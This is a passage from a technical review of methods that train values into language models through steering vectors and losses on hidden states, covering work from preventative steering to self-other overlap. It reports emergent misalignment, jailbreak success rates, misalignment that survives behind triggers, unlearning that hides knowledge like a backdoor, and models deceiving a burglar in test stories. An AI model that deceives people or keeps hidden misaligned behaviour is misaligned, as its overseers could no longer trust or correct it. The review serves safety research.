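| | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

Steering with the hallucination vector cut attack success by 39 to 85 percentage points, while hallucination rates stayed at 70% or above. Most of this drop came at coefficients up to 1.25, where all three models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time. The vector therefore affected refusals far more than hallucination, the trait it was meant to prevent. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points within any sweep, and coherence held steady or rose slightly, so these usual checks would not have revealed the safety change.

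The training data is part of the explanation. Without steering, 61% of attacks on Llama succeeded after training on the hallucination data, compared with 8% after training on the sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data weakens refusal and that the vector mostly counteracts this. That would make sense if the data teaches a model to answer when it should decline, since declining to invent an answer and declining a harmful request may work in similar ways inside the network.

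The gains were uneven. On Llama, attack success fell to a low of 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25, then rose at higher coefficients. On XSTest, compliance levelled off at 25–30% for the smaller Qwen model and 37–43% for the larger one, even as rates on the other two benchmarks approached zero.

Sycophancy steering moved the benchmarks in conflicting directions, so a model could appear safer, less safe or unchanged depending on which one was used. On Llama, HarmBench attack success rose while XSTest compliance fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On the smaller Qwen model, HarmBench improved, StrongREJECT improved from 17% to 5%, and XSTest got slightly worse. On the larger Qwen model, HarmBench did not change, StrongREJECT improved from 67% to 61%, and XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%.

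Every figure comes from a single training run, and Tang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. A fall of 39 to 85 points in three separate models is unlikely to be chance, but a rise from 8.2% to 11.9% in one model could well be. The steering layers for the 14-billion-parameter model are a guess, scaled up from the 7-billion one, and might not be the best choice. The audit used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark built to catch models that refuse too much, so its results don't show whether the hallucination-steered models became better at recognising harmful requests or refused more of everything.

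Hallucination was hard to suppress in the audit, but a coefficient of 1.25 was enough in Chen and Arditi's follow-up experiment. These results don't necessarily conflict. The coefficients aren't comparable because the two studies used different data and Chen and Arditi added the vector at every layer.

### Comparison with other defences

Preventative steering has several simpler alternatives for keeping fine-tuning from damaging a model. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compares these methods from the point of view of a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and wants to prevent broad misalignment without stopping customers from teaching the model what they want.

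The study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, about insecure code, law, medicine and security, with 5,400 examples from each. It tested these defences:

- **KL penalty.** An auxiliary loss that grows as the model's predictions on the training data move away from those of the original model.
- **Feature-distance penalty (LDIFS).** An auxiliary loss on the distance between the two models' activations.
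- **Preventative steering.** An "evil" vector with a coefficient of 5.
- **Inoculation prompting.** A system prompt during training that tells the model it is evil and malicious, which the developer removes afterwards.
- **Interleaving.** Ordinary, harmless examples mixed into the data, amounting to 5% extra.

Kaczér and colleagues also developed a selective form of interleaving. They scored each candidate example $d$ by how much worse deliberately misaligned models predict its answer than an aligned model does:

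$$s_d = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss per token, $\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}$ averages it over several misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. A high score marks an answer that a misaligned model would be unlikely to produce, so training on it counteracts misalignment. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, and training on them made the model less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out.

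The table below averages the results over the four datasets. The first two columns of results give the share of misaligned answers, first to general questions and then to questions in the field of the training data. "Altered arithmetic" is accuracy on problems where symbols such as + and × swap meanings, averaged over the three levels that involve a swap. The last column is accuracy on school maths problems after reinforcement learning, which used a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model.

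| Defence | Misaligned, general | Misaligned, trained field | Altered arithmetic | Maths after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 87.7% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% | not tested |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 91.0% |
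| Random interleaving | 2.2% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 91.3% |
| Selective interleaving | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% | not tested |

Preventative steering and selective interleaving prevented the most misalignment, with no meaningful difference between them. The defences differed greatly in their side effects. The KL penalty kept the model from learning the altered arithmetic, because that task requires predictions very unlike the original model's, but the model learned it without difficulty under preventative steering. Steering also raised accuracy from 41.6% to 48.8% on a reading task in Faroese, a language in which the model had little proficiency. About 4% of general answers were incoherent with preventative steering, compared with 13% with selective interleaving and 18% with no defence.

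The results were different in reinforcement learning. The small model started at 66.3% on the maths problems and reached 90.7% with ordinary training. With the evil vector added at a coefficient of 1, it did not improve, and at 5 it fell to 38.3%. A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model learns from answers it writes itself, and a strong vector makes those answers worse, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the answers are already written. These figures are averages of three runs, while almost all the other results in the study come from a single run.

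Kaczér and colleagues treat it as a drawback when a defence stops the model from learning the bad behaviour in the trained field. A provider might want to prevent harmful legal advice even if a customer asked for it, so the measure is more useful as a stand-in for any unusual behaviour that a customer wants in one field only. By that standard, steering suppressed too much, since it cut misaligned answers in law from 22.7% to 3.9%.

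The test for broad misalignment is weaker than the precise percentages suggest. It uses eight questions in three formats each, and a commenter on Samyani's work objected that eight questions are too few to support claims about small differences, however many answers a model gives to each. The original study of emergent misalignment supports this objection. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out, that study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on its eight chosen questions but only 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

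A model that gives few misaligned answers to standard questions can also still give them in contexts that resemble its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in the usual test, but with a system prompt about coding, which resembled the original training data, it still gave them on two of the eight questions. Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that their models may learn to show the trait only when a trigger is present. Samyani restored the training prompts at test time and found that preventative steering usually left less of this hidden behaviour than inoculation did, though the two were about equal for a model trained on examples of cheating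 at tasks.

The right coefficient still has to be found by trial and error. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which used preventative steering as a baseline in nine settings, tried coefficients of 1 and 5 and also chose 5.

### Projecting a direction out

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a direction during training instead of adding to it. If $v$ has length 1, the method replaces each activation with

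$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The formula for removing several directions at once is $h' = h - QQ^\top h$, where the columns of the matrix $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. In the earlier honesty example, the activation (4, 2) had a projection of 3.16 along the honesty vector. Removing that component leaves (1, 3), which has a projection of 0.

The projection removes the component along $v$ from the activations on the forward pass and from the gradient on the backward pass. Later layers therefore can't use that component, and earlier layers receive no signal to produce more or less of it. In the one-weight case, the model's output is 0 for any $w$, so the loss is always 1, its slope is 0, and $w$ doesn't change. This method has no coefficient to tune and doesn't overshoot, but because there is no gradient along $v$, it also doesn't reduce a trait that the model already has.

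Casademunt and colleagues found their directions with principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders, ablated them while fine-tuning a model on insecure code, and then tested the model without the ablation. Drake and Eberstadt report that the principal-component version cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. According to Nadaf, the drawback is that the method first needs a fully trained misaligned model, because the directions come from comparing a model before and after the harmful fine-tuning.

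Nadaf's own experiment avoids this. It starts from the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and passes identical responses through the model twice, once after a system prompt that describes the speaker as reckless and once after one that describes the same speaker as careful. Because the responses are identical, the difference in activations reflects the description of the speaker. Nadaf projected the resulting directions out at three layers throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Projecting the directions out after the harmful fine-tuning had finished removed only about a third of the model's misalignment.

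Blocking the same directions in the weight updates but not in the activations barely changed the rate (26.6% against 26.7%). Grant and colleagues had similarly failed when they tried deleting the gradient along the evil direction. These results suggest that the forward half of the projection accounts for most of its effect. As long as later layers can read the direction, the model learns to use it.

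In Nadaf's experiment, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. That score comes from the same judgements of alignment as the main result, so anything that makes the model's answers more benign will lower it. Nadaf concludes that the experiment can't distinguish removing misalignment from removing the model's ability to play a bad character. The random directions may also have carried much less of the model's normal activity, which would make them easy to outperform. In other sizes of Qwen2.5, Drake and Eberstadt's version of the projection also reduced misalignment more than random directions did, so the basic effect is not limited to one model.

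### Steering toward a wanted trait

Vector-Steered Policy Optimization uses a vector during training to instil a trait. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, designed it to address a common problem in reinforcement learning, which is that a reward can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows occasionally. For example, if none of the model's answers resist a misleading user, there is no resistance to reward.

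The method builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. Here, the model writes each answer in the group with a different steering coefficient, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The reward for an answer written with coefficient $\beta$ is

$$r = r_0 + \alpha\beta$$

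where $r_0$ is the score for the task, such as 1 for a correct answer, and $\alpha$ sets how much the trait counts. Training then works with each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

If $\alpha = 1$ and all five answers are correct, their rewards are 0.7, 0.85, 1, 1.15 and 1.3, and their advantages are about −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. Training makes the two answers with the most of the trait more likely and the two with the least less likely. If the most strongly steered answer is wrong instead, its reward drops to 0.3 and its advantage to −1.71, so training makes it less likely despite the trait.

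Both this method and preventative steering add a positive multiple of a trait's vector during training, yet one instils the trait and the other prevents it. The difference is whether the vector is present when training computes the gradient. In Zhang and colleagues' algorithm it isn't. They use it only to write the answers, then remove it and recalculate the probability of every token. The update depends on the ratio

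$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}$$

which compares the probability of token $o_t$, given the question $q$ and the answer so far, under the new weights and under the old ones. Neither probability includes the vector.

Suppose again that a model has one weight, $w$, which sets how strongly it shows a trait, and that $w$ starts at $w_0$. With the vector added, the model writes an answer that shows the trait at strength $w_0 + c$. If training rewards that answer, the unsteered model has to reproduce it without the vector, so the loss is $(w - (w_0 + c))^2$ and training ends at $w = w_0 + c$. In preventative steering, by contrast, the answers come from a fixed dataset and the vector helps the model match them, so the weights have less to learn. Zou and colleagues train a vector into the weights by matching the activations of a steered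 frozen model, which also instils the trait because the copy being trained has no vector added to it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method mainly on Qwen3-4B. They made the vectors from 200 of the model's answers, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote in two opposite styles, such as expert and elementary. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training toward expert explanations raised a "level of expertise" score from 26.3 to 64.3 and accuracy from 44.0% to 75.4%. Ordinary GRPO with a reward for expert style reached only 30.6 on expertise and 63.5% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged the level of expertise, but the researchers report that other judges gave similar results.

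The experiment closest to testing a human value measured whether the model would still answer correctly when the prompt suggested a wrong answer. Training with steered answers raised its accuracy from 23.6% to 64.2% and made it agree with the misleading prompt less often. Ordinary GRPO did worse, even though its reward favoured correct answers, because many groups of sampled answers contained no correct one to learn from.

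Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified problem with a single choice, the method needs fewer training steps than an ordinary trait reward when steering shifts enough probability toward the best option. In practice the coefficients have to stay small because the ratio is computed as if the unsteered model had written each answer, an approximation that becomes less accurate as the vector gets stronger.

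The method also assumes that the vector represents the intended trait. The bonus $\alpha\beta$ rewards the coefficient, and no part of the reward measures whether the answer shows the trait. If a vector for honesty partly tracks formal wording, training will also reward formality and change the weights to make the model more formal.

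## Training losses applied to hidden states

A developer can also use a value vector in the training loss. The loss measures how far the model's activations, or hidden states, are from the ones the developer wants, and training changes the weights to reduce that distance. The trained model then produces the desired activations with no vector added when it runs.

### Matching a shifted activation

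An early method of this kind is low-rank representation adaptation, the technique that Zou and colleagues used in 2023 to train the effect of steering into low-rank adapters. If $h_0$ is the activation of the frozen copy and $h_\theta$ that of the copy in training, the loss is the distance from $h_\theta$ to the shifted target:

$$L = \lVert h_\theta - (h_0 + c\,v) \rVert$$

The adapters initially have no effect, so $h_\theta = h_0$ and the loss equals the length of $c\,v$. In the earlier example, the dishonest activation is (1, 3) and the honesty vector is (3, −1), so with $c = 1$ the target is (4, 2) and the loss starts at 3.16. It falls to 1.58 when the activation reaches (2.5, 2.5) and to zero at (4, 2). If the activation overshoots to (7, 1), the loss rises back to 3.16.

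The target includes $h_0$, which differs from text to text, so training tends to shift the activation only along $v$ and preserve the rest. The method doesn't need example answers, but it depends entirely on the vector because no other part of the loss is specific to honesty. Self-other overlap uses a similar distance but takes its target from the model's activations on a matching prompt about someone else.

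### Tuning honesty into Llama 2

Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, used cosine similarity in place of distance. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. A loss that tunes a direction into the model can take the form

$$L = 1 - \cos(h, v) = 1 - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

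To tune a direction out, training penalises similarity to it instead.

The two losses reach zero at different activations. At (4, 2), the distance loss above is zero, but the cosine similarity with (3, −1) is 0.71, so the cosine loss is still 0.29 and training continues. The cosine loss reaches zero only when the activation points exactly along $v$, and then the activation can't also encode anything else the model has computed about the text. This is consistent with Ackerman's finding that tuning a vector in until the loss was too low made the model write nonsense.

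The experiments used Llama-2-13b-chat. To find the honesty vector, Ackerman showed the model true and false statements, each once with an honest persona and correct label and once with a dishonest persona and incorrect label. The first principal component of the activations tracked whether the answer was the letter A or B, so Ackerman used the second, which separated honest from dishonest. Training changed only attention weights, which control what a layer brings in from earlier tokens. For comparison, Ackerman trained other copies at the same layers with an ordinary token loss, which rewards the model for producing a particular letter. Ackerman also compared the results with steering the untuned model during inference.

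The results depended on the test. On simple true-or-false claims like those in training, both kinds of tuning for honesty made the model slightly more accurate. Among the copies tuned for dishonesty, the one trained to produce wrong letters was much better at calling true claims false and false claims true, while those trained with the cosine loss either called everything false or answered almost at random. Similarly, stronger live steering toward dishonesty mostly made the model answer "false" more often. The vector evidently tracked that answer as well as dishonesty.

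The cosine loss did better than the token loss on tasks less like the training data. On two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, it beat the token loss and roughly matched live steering at its best settings. On everyday dilemmas, the cosine-tuned models gave both the most and the least honest answers. When asked how to explain being late after a party, the dishonest model made up a traffic jam. Ackerman used the dilemmas mainly as a qualitative check, and there were too few to measure the size of the advantage.

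On TruthfulQA, the honest model was also harder than the original to steer toward dishonesty later, but the token-tuned model was not. Tuning generally raised prediction error on Wikipedia passages by less than 1%, though that measure would miss most changes in how a model treats people.

In this first account, Ackerman used the cosine loss alone and called a combined loss "too tricky to get right, and ultimately unnecessary". A more formal paper later in 2024 combined the cosine loss with a token loss, as $L = L_{\text{token}} + \lambda L_{\text{cos}}$. The token term encourages usable answers while the cosine term moves the activations.

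### Circuit breakers

Some of the researchers behind low-rank representation adaptation published a defence called circuit breakers in 2024. It uses a loss with two parts:

$$L = a\,L_{\text{away}} + b\,L_{\text{keep}}$$

The first part applies to harmful text and is the cosine similarity between the trained model's activation and the original model's, set to zero when the angle between them is 90 degrees or more. For example, if the original activation is (4, 2), an activation of (−1, 2) makes this part zero because the two are perpendicular. The second part applies to ordinary text and is the distance between the two models' activations, much like the feature-distance penalty that Kaczér and colleagues tested. The weights $a$ and $b$ set the balance between blocking harmful output and preserving everything else.

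The defence targets the harmful content a model produces rather than the wording of the request. Attackers can reword a request endlessly, but a model that complies still has to compute that content. Training redirects the activations that normally accompany it, so the answer becomes incoherent.

The first part of the loss specifies only where an activation should not point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, so very different changes to the weights can satisfy this part. The loss is equally low whether the model loses the harmful content or keeps it in a form that later layers no longer use in the same way.

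### AntiPaSTO

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026), first released in January, trains a model to move in two opposite directions in order to control its honesty without anyone labelling answers as honest. Clark argues that human labels become less reliable as models become more capable than the people who judge them, and that training on such labels favours answers that merely look honest.

The training data is 800 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair differ only in whether they describe the model as honest or dishonest, as in "You are honest" followed by a question about the capital of France. The model reads each prompt but doesn't answer. At the last token, the activations for the two prompts are about 95% the same. If the model would go on to write "Paris" after one prompt and "Berlin" after the other, the remaining difference should contain some of the information that determines which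 it writes. Clark acknowledges that some of that information may instead be in the activations of earlier tokens.

Clark doesn't simply average these differences, because a direction that separates the prompts may steer poorly, as in AxBench. AntiPaSTO instead uses gradient descent to learn a change in the weights. The change depends on a coefficient $\alpha$ that can be +1, 0 or −1:

$$W'(\alpha) = U\,(S + \alpha\,\Delta S)\,R(\alpha)\,V^\top + W_{\text{res}}$$

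The method first splits a weight matrix into input directions $V$, output directions $U$ and strengths $S$ that connect them, plus a fixed remainder $W_{\text{res}}$. It then learns an adjustment $\Delta S$ and a rotation $R$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes both and restores the original model. As in the other methods, the whole effect is in the weights, but an operator can still switch it off or reverse it by changing $\alpha$.

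The loss starts from the gap between the activations on the two prompts in the original model, $d = h_{\text{honest}} - h_{\text{dishonest}}$. Let $\delta_+$ be the change in this gap when $\alpha = +1$, and $\delta_-$ the change when $\alpha = -1$. Training lowers the quantity

$$A = \cos(\delta_+, d)\,\cos(\delta_-, d) \times \frac{\lVert P\delta_+\rVert\,\lVert P\delta_-\rVert}{\lVert \delta_+\rVert\,\lVert \delta_-\rVert}$$

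where $P$ projects onto a small set of directions, eight by default, chosen because they distinguish the prompts and because the adapter can affect them. The product of cosines is −1 when one setting widens the gap along $d$ and the other narrows it, and positive when both push the same way. The fraction measures how much of each change lies within the chosen directions. If the cosines are 0.8 and −0.6, their product is −0.48. If only half the length of each change survives the projection, the fraction is 0.25 and $A$ is only −0.12.

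Training doesn't determine which sign of $\alpha$ means honest, so someone has to check afterwards on a small validation set. The method therefore needs a few human judgements beyond the two words, though far fewer than training on preferred answers.

### Separation that changes nothing

Losses that reward separation have a basic flaw, which is easiest to see with three numbers. Suppose two prompts both produce the activation (3, 1, 0), and training rewards making the two activations point in opposite directions. Suppose also that no later layer uses the third number. Training can set it to $k$ for one prompt and $-k$ for the other, which gives

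$$\cos = \frac{10 - k^2}{10 + k^2}$$

This falls from 1 at $k = 0$ to −0.82 at $k = 10$ and −0.998 at $k = 100$. The loss looks excellent, but the model's answers don't change at all. A loss that rewards distance instead of opposite directions is worse, because the distance is $2k$ and can grow without limit. This happened during AntiPaSTO's development, when gradient descent drove the honest and dishonest activations apart along dimensions that the model was not using. Low-rank representation adaptation avoids this problem because any movement away from its fixed target raises the loss, even along an unused dimension.

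Training also sometimes failed by making the model more confident in its original answer without changing any decisions.

In AntiPaSTO, the cosines and the fraction ignore length, so doubling both changes does not lower $A$. As a further safeguard, AntiPaSTO places two constraints on the model's outputs, each of which adds a penalty only when the model violates it.

The coherence constraint limits how much of the probability for the next token can move from some tokens to others. The limit depends on how uncertain the original model was:

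$$\theta = 0.3\sqrt{H + 0.1}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the original prediction. When the model is certain, $H$ is zero and at most about 9% of the probability can move without a penalty. At an entropy of 2, where many continuations are plausible, the limit is about 43%. The constraint gives extra weight to the worst tokens, so it still penalizes a few garbled words when the average across tokens is good.

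The monotonicity constraint requires the model's preference between two answers to move in opposite directions at $\alpha = +1$ and $\alpha = -1$. Clark switches the constraint off for the first half of training because it makes the early steps unstable.

When Clark removed each constraint in turn, the score on the test described below fell from 21.4 for the full method to 17.5 without monotonicity and 5.2 without the coherence limit. In principle, monotonicity is the constraint that rules out an empty separation, since an unused dimension can't change any preference. The coherence limit would allow one, because the outputs stay the same. The coherence limit probably mattered more in practice because dimensions in a real transformer are rarely completely unused. Most layers rescale an activation by its overall size before they use it, so one enormous number shrinks all the others and eventually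 garbles the text.

The form of the adapter mattered even more. Replacing the rotating adapters with ordinary low-rank ones gave a score of 1.0, although Zou and colleagues used ordinary low-rank adapters without trouble for a fixed target in one direction.

### Results on moral dilemmas

The test used DailyDilemmas, an existing set of 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas with labels for the values on each side. In one, a project manager has to decide whether to report a colleague who uses company resources for a personal project. Clark used the labels that concern the person making the decision and added 40 control questions, on subjects such as arithmetic and favourite colours, where honesty should not affect the answers.

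The score, called Steering F1, depends on how many yes-or-no answers change. With $N$ as the number of honesty answers that change in the intended direction minus the number that change in the wrong one, or zero if that is negative, it combines

$$P = \frac{N}{N + \text{changed control answers}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R = \frac{N}{\text{all honesty questions}}$$

The basic score is the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R$ on a scale of 0 to 100. Clark also adjusts it for the model's initial confidence and for weak effects.

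On Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2, compared with 4.5 for a simple instruction to be honest or dishonest, a 6.9-fold difference. Activation addition scored zero. Prompts that GPT-4o-mini wrote for the task are a better comparison. They scored 13.0, which reduces AntiPaSTO's advantage to 2.4-fold. In ablation experiments on the same model, the full method scored only 21.4, so the size of its gain is uncertain even against simple prompting.

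AntiPaSTO's largest problem is its effect on the control questions, such as the model's favourite colour. It changed 29.9% of the honesty answers but 47.0% of the control answers, compared with 10.0% and 13.4% for simple prompting. This is a large off-target effect, even if AntiPaSTO's overall score is higher.

The table gives honesty results across models. For the three largest models, the AntiPaSTO figures are the best runs from a search over settings, and most of the random starting points failed.

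| Model | AntiPaSTO | Simple prompting | Control answers AntiPaSTO changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 38.7 | 0.0 | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.2 | 0.0 | 20.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 31.2 | 4.5 | 47.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.5 | 0.6 | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 2.6 | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (best run) | 9.4 | 19.9 | 50.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B (best run) | 43.9 | 17.2 | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (best run) | 25.7 | 0.0 or 8.3 | 45.3% |

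Clark reports both prompting figures for Qwen3-14B without explaining the difference. The method can clearly work on models with 12 to 14 billion weights, but picking the best of many runs gives it an advantage in the comparison with prompting. It still did worse than prompting on Llama. Prompting is also imprecise, changing 73.3% of the control answers on Qwen3-4B and 53.8% on Gemma-3-4B.

Clark also trained adapters for five other values on Gemma-3-1B. AntiPaSTO had the highest average score for ambition, friendliness, responsibility and tradition, while the engineered prompts scored highest on courage. With only three runs per value, most of these differences are too small to distinguish from noise. Friendliness, for example, averaged 12.8 with a standard deviation of 15.1.

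AntiPaSTO may have an advantage over prompting, because safety-trained models often refuse prompts to play a dishonest character or announce that they are pretending. In OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, prompts for honesty and dishonesty both moved answers to honesty questions in the same direction. Steering toward honesty and dishonesty with AntiPaSTO moved them in opposite directions, with a total range of 0.8 on a logarithmic scale of probability. But the same adapter moved answers to the arithmetic questions by 1.0 and to the arbitrary preference questions by 1.6, so its effect was not specific to honesty.

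### Hiding knowledge or removing it

Losses on hidden states are also common in unlearning, which aims to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced a set of test questions on hazardous subjects and an unlearning method called CUT, which reduced accuracy on these questions to chance while leaving MMLU scores almost unchanged. Attacks that easily extracted hazardous knowledge from the original model failed after CUT. The obvious interpretation was that CUT had removed the knowledge.

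More recent evidence points the other way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which Anthropic published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models after unlearning on the cybersecurity part of the benchmark. They compared individual neurons, the small units inside a layer, before and after unlearning to find out how each family of methods lowered accuracy and whether the facts remained. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Shone and Dunlap compare the mechanism to a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. Here the forbidden subject would be the trigger for answering badly.

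Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by testing models' outputs. A controlled study described in Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) found that models that passed standard tests of forgetting gave different results when researchers changed the questions and prompts. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, also note that supposedly erased knowledge is often recoverable. They suspect that one cause is the failure to edit the embedding layer, which turns each token into its starting vector before any other layer runs.

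A loss on hidden states has the same limitation when it targets a value. It measures activations at certain layers on certain texts, and a low loss shows only that those activations have changed. When Ackerman tuned the honesty direction out of Llama 2, similarity to the vector fell to zero at the trained layer, but the other layers kept much the same pattern. A model trained against dishonesty in this way could lose the signal that the loss measures and still be able to deceive. The unlearning results concern facts, and traits may behave differently, but the results are still a strong reason to test a trained model on unfamiliar inputs and after further training before concluding that a trait is gone.

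Another approach is to keep the unwanted material separate from the start. Anthropic and collaborators at AE Studio tested a method called GRAM, which adds groups of extra neurons to every layer and updates only the matching group when the model learns from a given category of dual-use data. A developer can then remove that group. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used the method in its production models. The method also depends on sorting the training data by subject, which would be much harder for a trait like dishonesty because it can appear in text about anything.

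## Making representations of self and other, or machine and human, more alike

A training loss can aim at better behaviour by making two sets of activations more alike, without specifying honesty or any other value. Self-other overlap brings a model's activations on text about someone else closer to its activations on text about itself, in the hope that it will treat others more as it would treat itself. Work on representational alignment compares how a model relates actions or objects to one another with how people relate them.

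### Why overlap might reduce deception

Researchers at AE Studio introduced the method in July 2024 in the post *Self-Other Overlap*. The idea comes from research on empathy. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) cites studies of people who have performed extreme acts of altruism. These people show unusually similar responses to their own distress and to another person's in a brain region involved in empathy. People with psychopathic traits show less overlap when they see others in pain and are more likely to deceive. Another study found that altruists lie less when the lie would hurt someone.

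These findings are correlations, so they don't show that increasing the overlap would make anyone more honest. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) comes closer to testing the cause by simulating a food-sharing game between artificial agents that regulate their own internal state. Agents helped a partner when their own state was coupled to the partner's, but not when they could only observe it. But the coupling made the partner's need part of what each agent regulated, and making two activations similar doesn't necessarily change a model's goals in that way.

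To deceive someone, a model has to keep its own information separate from what the other person is meant to believe, so making its representations of self and other more alike might make deception harder.

### One training step

Training starts with a pair of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, "you" plan to steal an item and have to recommend a room to yourself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and you have to recommend a room to Bob. The model runs once on each prompt, and the researchers record the activations $a$ that the attention part of one chosen layer produces. The loss is the mean squared difference between them:

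$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{\text{self}} - a_i^{\text{other}}\right)^2$$

If the activation is (4, 2) for the prompt about the model and (1, 3) for the prompt about Bob, the loss is (3² + 1²)/2 = 5. Gradient descent then adjusts low-rank adapters to reduce the loss, and this repeats with other items and wordings.

The loss is zero when both activations are (4, 2). Developers want this outcome because a model has no reason to mislead itself. But the loss is also zero when both are (1, 3), or when both are (0, 0) and the layer has lost the information. So the loss alone doesn't determine whether the model treats Bob as it treats itself or starts treating itself as it treats Bob. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that a model might come to deceive itself, but reply that believing falsehoods would probably hurt its performance. However, their loss for language models has no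 term that rewards performance.

### The burglar test

The main test is a story in which the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal the same valuable object. One room contains that object, another contains a cheap one, and only the model knows which is which. Bob asks where the valuable object is, and the model has to recommend a room. Recommending the room with the cheap object counts as deception. Carauleanu and colleagues trained three models with five random seeds each and tested every trained copy on 250 versions of the story, with rooms and objects that had not appeared in training.

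They also tested seven variations that changed Bob's name, the goal's wording or the question's wording, alone and in combination. Two further scenarios set the same conflict in a treasure hunt and an escape room. MT-Bench scores general conversational ability out of 10. In "Perspectives", the model and Bob have seen the same kind of object in different rooms, and the model has to say where Bob thinks the object is.

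| Measure, before → after training | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-27B | CalmeRys-78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, main story | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 2.7% |
| Deception, average of seven variations | 56.7% → 12.4% | 98.4% → 9.9% | 100% → 0.8% |
| Deception, treasure hunt | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |
| Deception, escape room | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |
| MT-Bench | 7.26 → 7.30 | 8.81 → 8.40 | 8.96 → 8.50 |
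| Perspectives accuracy | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 95.2% |

Asking the models to be honest with Bob had almost no effect, but training had a large effect, which carried over to the treasure hunt and the escape room in the two bigger models. The figures depend on the set-up. The workshop abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a drop from 95.2% to 15.9% for the same Mistral model.

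It is less clear that the models became honest. In every deception scenario, the honest answer is the room with the valuable object, so a model that had learned to name that room regardless of the question would also score well. Perspectives can't rule this out, because both of its rooms contain the valuable object. The models' explanations are also inconclusive. One trained model correctly sent Bob to the dining room, then added that the plastic fork in the bedroom was "a decoy to mislead others". Testing the models on a story in which Bob wants the cheap object would be a useful check.

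The link between overlap and honesty is also uncertain in one of the models. Carauleanu and colleagues measured the distance between self and other activations on 52 pairs of prompts. Averaged over the layers' feed-forward parts, the distance fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys, but it stayed at 0.527 in Gemma, even though Gemma's deception had fallen by 91 points. They then measured Gemma's attention parts and found a drop from 11 to 7.67, but this is weaker evidence because they chose that measure after seeing the first result. The experiment also lacks a control in which training brings unrelated pairs of prompts together, so some of the effect could come from disturbing that layer in any way.

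### An agent that ignores its partner

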